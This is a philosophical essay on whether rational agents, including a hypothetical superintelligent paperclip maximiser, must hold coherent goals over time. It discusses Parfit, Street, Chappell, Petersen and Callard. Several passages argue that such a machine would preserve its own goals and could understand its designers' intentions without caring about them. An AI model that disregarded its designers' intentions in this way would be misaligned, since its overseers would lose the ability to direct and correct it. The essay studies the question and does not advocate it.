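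Petersen next argues that coherence extends over time. He uses Parfit's example of a man who cares about pain normally, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. The man would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one next Wednesday, although on Tuesday he will mind the pain as much as anyone. He has no false beliefs, so Parfit concludes that the preference itself is irrational. Bostrom replies that the man could still be excellent at choosing means to his ends, which is all Bostrom requires of a superintelligence.

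The philosopher Sharon Street describes such a life. As Petersen reports the example, Hortense, whom Street calls "a person at war with herself", books painful surgery for Tuesdays to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows that on Tuesday she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to stop herself from cancelling. She could hire thugs to carry her to the hospital, but her Tuesday self will know every detail of the plan and will try to defeat it.

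Petersen says that Hortense seems to change her final goals twice a week rather than keep a single odd one. She therefore fails to preserve her goals, which makes her instrumentally irrational by Bostrom's own standards. Petersen argues that an agent can settle on a plan only if it expects a kind of cooperation from its later selves, and a later self with fundamentally different goals is arguably a different person.

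But Hortense doesn't choose to change and can't prevent it. Given that the change is coming, hiring thugs is a sensible way to get what she wants on Monday, and on the present-aim theory it could even be what she has most reason to do. The young nobleman did something similar with a legal document, and his plan was not incoherent just because he expected his older self to fight it. An agent can get a later self to carry out a plan by controlling that self as well as by cooperating with it.

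If the thugs charge more than Hortense saves by going without anaesthetic, she should pay for the anaesthetic and avoid the fuss, an option Street mentions. Petersen notes that she would then behave as we do, though perhaps for different reasons. Her agony on Tuesday would still not be one of her reasons for choosing the anaesthetic.

Planning does seem to require some concern for what happens later. *The Politics of the Self* imagines creatures called Super-Anchorites, whose lives consist of very brief moments. At each moment, a Super-Anchorite cares only about what it does and what happens to it then, so it could hardly book an operation for next week. Hortense, by contrast, wants the operation to take place on Tuesday. She doesn't care how it will feel, but planning doesn't require her to.

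### Indifference that lasts through Tuesday

Street, who set out to defend Future-Tuesday Indifference, also describes a man who has it without inner conflict. Chappell (2009), in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, calls him Indy. Because of some bizarre evolutionary history, Indy's psychology changes in a regular cycle that happens to coincide with Tuesdays. He still feels pain on those days, but with something like the detachment of a Buddhist monk, and he never regrets having scheduled it. Street argues that he is not so obviously irrational once we imagine him in detail.

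Chappell replies that Indy may not be indifferent to Tuesdays. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding pain. Perhaps he avoids suffering like everyone else, and pain doesn't make him suffer on Tuesdays.

Chappell tests this by having Indy choose between moderate suffering on Wednesday and a machine that gives him the full experience of intense suffering next Tuesday, if necessary by making him believe it is Wednesday. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all, and if he chooses Tuesday, he no longer looks reasonable. Petersen largely agrees. He accepts that Indy is coherent, but only because Indy can be seen as always avoiding the distress that pain normally causes.

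Chappell thinks a better test of the indifference is a person whose psychology is the same all week and whose preferences refer to Tuesday as such. He finds this person just as irrational. But this person ranks the options the same way every day, and would protest on the Tuesday only because the machine had deceived him about the date. If he is irrational, the reason can't be a conflict between his earlier and later selves. So the demand for coherence over time may exclude Hortense, but it doesn't exclude an equally strange preference that never changes, such as a machine could have for useless paperclips.

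### Successors and predecessors

Petersen extends the idea of cooperating with later selves to software agents, which can copy themselves, swap memories and redesign their own minds. Bostrom suggests that it might sometimes be better to distinguish such agents by their goals than by their bodies or memories. He calls a series of processes that pursue the same goal a "teleological thread". Petersen calls the later selves and descendants in a thread "successors", and the earlier selves and ancestors "predecessors". His argument runs roughly as follows.

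1. The paperclip machine aims its successors at its own goals, and it will see no real difference between a future self and a descendant.
2. Its predecessors aimed it at their goals in the same way, so what they wanted is at least highly relevant to what its own goal is.
3. Its human designers are among its predecessors. They wanted clips that hold paper together, so the machine will take its goal to be making useful ones.
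4. The designers have predecessors too, and no sharp lines separate their goals from other people's.
5. The machine will therefore look for a goal that coheres with everybody's goals, and doing this plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

The fourth step is there because a designer might have harmful goals, such as turning everyone into paperclips. The machine would treat the designer's goals as one part of a much larger set.

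Petersen compares his argument to attempts by Nagel and Parfit to extend concern for one's own future into concern for other people. Critics usually object that I later benefit from a sacrifice I make for my future self, but not from one I make for a stranger. This objection assumes a clear difference between my future self and other people, which Petersen thinks is hard to believe in once we consider a program that can duplicate itself.

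Goal preservation gives the machine a reason to care about its successors' goals, but not its predecessors'. If it adopted its predecessors' goals, it would serve what they wanted, which may not be what it wants. It needs to know what they meant only if its own goal refers to their intentions, as the envelope machine's does. Otherwise, it could understand its designers' intentions perfectly without caring about them.

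Petersen's later paper contains a similar case. Evolution designed human beings, imperfectly, to reproduce, but he denies that this makes reproduction our one true final goal. The comparison isn't exact, because evolution has no intentions. But parents do, and many people know precisely what their parents hoped for and want something else.

The lack of sharp lines between itself and others also gives a machine little reason to weigh everyone's goals. Someone who wants a red scarf needn't accept an orange one just because red shades gradually into orange. Similarly, a machine could give full weight to the goals of its exact copies, a little to those of its designers, and none to those of people it has never dealt with.

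The people from whom an agent got a goal matter more when the goal is not fully worked out. Suppose Ines got the idea of not favouring one's own from her grandmother, who ran a soup kitchen but never missed a grandchild's birthday. If Ines is unsure how far to take the idea, it makes sense to ask what her grandmother had in mind. The answer could help her make the value more definite, but she would not have to accept it.

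### A coherent Caligula

Some philosophers in the Kantian tradition think that an agent with a consistent policy for acting in the world is already ethical. Petersen names Christine Korsgaard as perhaps the view's best defender. He also cites Gibbard's (1999) reply, in *Morality as consistency in living*, that a thoroughly coherent Caligula who tries to maximise suffering seems possible. Petersen therefore relies on both coherence and the beliefs about blurred boundaries between agents that he thinks any superintelligence will have.

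It isn't clear that these beliefs would reform Caligula. If he came to believe that no sharp line separates him from other people, he might see no reason to exempt himself and start torturing himself too, which would make him more impartial but no kinder. He would also pay close attention to other people's goals so that he could frustrate them. To take their side, he would have to treat their goals as possible versions of his own, and he already knows what he wants. His goal may be partly vague, and he might wonder whether boredom counts as suffering, but he can answer that question without becoming benevolent.

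Petersen admits an exception for simple goals. Perhaps programmers could specify a paperclip's exact alloy, shape and range of sizes, and build a superintelligence that only wanted as many of these paperclips as possible. It would have nothing to learn about its goal, so his argument wouldn't apply. He is inclined to doubt that a real superintelligence could have such a simple goal, but grants that if it could, we would "still be in serious trouble".

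He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%, partly because his argument needs six claims to be true together. He doesn't break this estimate down, but to illustrate with invented figures, if each claim had a probability of 0.82 given the ones before it, the probability of all six would be 0.82⁶, or about 0.30. A few weaker steps would lower the total considerably. The backward step to predecessors and the final step to everybody's goals each seem to have a probability of 0.5 at most, and if both were at 0.5 while the other four stayed at 0.82, the total would fall to about 0.11.

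### Choosing what to start with

By 2020, Petersen was more cautious. In *Machines learning values*, he describes his earlier paper as the best comfort he could find in response to Bostrom, and calls that comfort "pretty cold". He doesn't repeat the 30% estimate. He still thinks an agent can make a vague final goal definite by seeking coherence, but he now says that designers must give the agent suitable values to begin with.

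Petersen proposes combining many simple values. If a machine were rewarded only for seeing smiles, it might fill the universe with tiny smiling faces. If designers also rewarded it for laughter, contented sighs, people's reports that they are happy, and a lack of coercion, it would have to balance these. In doing so, it might come to think that a single thing, happiness, underlies most of them, and try to find out what happiness is. Petersen admits that finding the right mixture would be very hard, and that with a superintelligence we would probably get only one attempt.

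He also changes his account of coherence, which in 2016 he considered too formal to count as a goal. In 2020 he says we could call maximal coherence the agent's true and fixed final goal, which it can't learn. This seems to accept one side of Hume's dilemma, since the agent now learns its other goals by measuring them against a goal it never revises. But he adds that an agent could not seek coherence purely for its own sake, because it must already want something.

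To illustrate the problem of combining values, Petersen uses the example of Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist who had to choose between jobs at Columbia and Harvard. Petersen invents scores for three things Raiffa might have cared about, and two sets of weights for them.

| | Research | Comfort | Culture | Total with weights 5, 3, 2 | Total with weights 3, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 | 67 | 61 |
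| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 | 61 | 69 |

Both sets of weights are consistent, and they favour different jobs. Petersen thinks one answer can still be better, because otherwise we wouldn't agonise over such choices. The real Raiffa and his wife scored ten objectives, committed to the result in every way except formally, and then waited a week to see how they slept. In effect, they gave their later selves some authority to judge whether they had chosen the right weights.

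A later self can also make a vague value definite in whatever way suits it. Petersen calls this "thinkful wishing". We decide that we only ever wanted what we have, whereas in wishful thinking we believe that we have what we want. A machine that has run out of suitable wire might conclude that staples had always counted as paperclips. The older Ines might similarly decide that "far ahead" never ruled out leaving everything to her children. The younger Ines has good reason to consult her about what the value means, but less reason to believe her if the answer saves the older Ines a lot of money.

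### Working towards a value one does not yet grasp

Ines at least knows roughly what she means by fairness to strangers. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) discusses people who work to acquire a value they have barely begun to understand, and calls this aspiration. Suppose Ines takes a class in classical music, although most of it bores her. She pinches herself to stay awake in concerts, promises herself chocolate if she gets to the end of an opera, and arranges to meet a friend at the symphony so that she won't go to a film instead. She does all this because she suspects there is something in the music that she can't yet hear.

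Callard adapts a dilemma from the philosopher Galen Strawson that closely resembles Hume's. If Ines's love of music follows from values she already has, she is only working out their consequences. If it doesn't, she has changed, but not through her own agency. Callard thinks the dilemma depends on assuming that the earlier self must set the standard for the later one. In aspiration, the later self sets the standard, and the earlier self is "not the lender but the borrower of normative authority". Ines measures her present efforts against the woman who will understand music, and tries to live up to her.

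Ines takes the class because of her present inkling that music is worth the trouble, so the future isn't causing the present. But whether that inkling is a good one and whether she is making progress both depend on the appreciation she is trying to reach.

Callard distinguishes aspiration from making a vague goal specific. Someone who wants an entertaining evening may not know whether she will go to a party or stay in with a film, but she knows enough to finish her work in the afternoon. The part of her goal that she already understands is enough to explain why she does this. Ines, by contrast, can say that she bought a bus pass to get to her music class, but she can't say exactly why she is taking the class. She also can't judge her own progress with much confidence, so she relies on her teacher.

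Ines also can't acquire the value just by looking for coherence. Callard imagines a woman who realises that, given her feminist values, she ought to value a form of political activism, but who is still indifferent to it. If this is right, the reasoning Petersen describes could show a person what she ought to care about without making her care about it.

Ines gives her later view authority, though she can't fully defer to it because she doesn't yet know what it will be. When a slow movement seems dull, she takes this as a sign that she may not be hearing it properly. Her reason for taking the class is more than a prediction that she will be glad she did, which a pill could also make true. And unlike someone who waits for a transformative experience to change her, she changes herself gradually and can notice along the way whether listening closely is starting to be rewarding.

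Treating a later view this way seems rational. People who refused to act on a value until they fully understood it would miss a lot. Callard mentions going to college for an education that only college can teach us to appreciate, and dating in order to love someone.

The main objection, which Callard credits to Samuel Scheffler and Matt Boyle, is that the value of music, rather than her later self, guides Ines. The music is already good, and her later self will only be better at hearing that it is. On this view, the older Ines is like an expert, whose opinion matters only because it is likely to be right.

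Callard answers that pinching oneself is normally, if anything, a sign of not appreciating music. We can see it as a response to the value of music only because Ines is trying to become someone who listens without pinching herself, so we have to mention her later self anyway. Callard adds that the choice between the two descriptions makes little difference, because she understands the self in terms of what it values.

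This is a good account of what Ines is doing, but it doesn't show that her later self's approval makes it worth doing. Imagine a cult recruit who is working just as hard to admire the cult's leader. She also begins with an inkling, relies on people who are further along, and looks up to the person she hopes to become. If she succeeds, she will approve of every step. Callard acknowledges that aspirants may have to give up known goods for something unknown that may not be good. The recruit may be unable to tell that she is in a worse position than Ines.

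So the aspirant's trust in her later self needs some support from outside the project. Ines can point to times when a piece of music has already moved her. She can also point to friends who love music, whose judgment she trusts about other things, and who would not mind if she gave up the class. The recruit may have only the word of people who want her to join.

Ines's expected drift on inheritance isn't aspiration, because she isn't working towards it, but she could turn part of it into aspiration. If she suspects that parents see something in caring most for their own children that she has missed, she could spend her Saturdays helping to look after her cousin's twins to try to find out what it is. She would then have a reason to treat her view of "far ahead" as provisional while she learned, and she could still refuse to give any authority to an opinion she formed because she had a mortgage.
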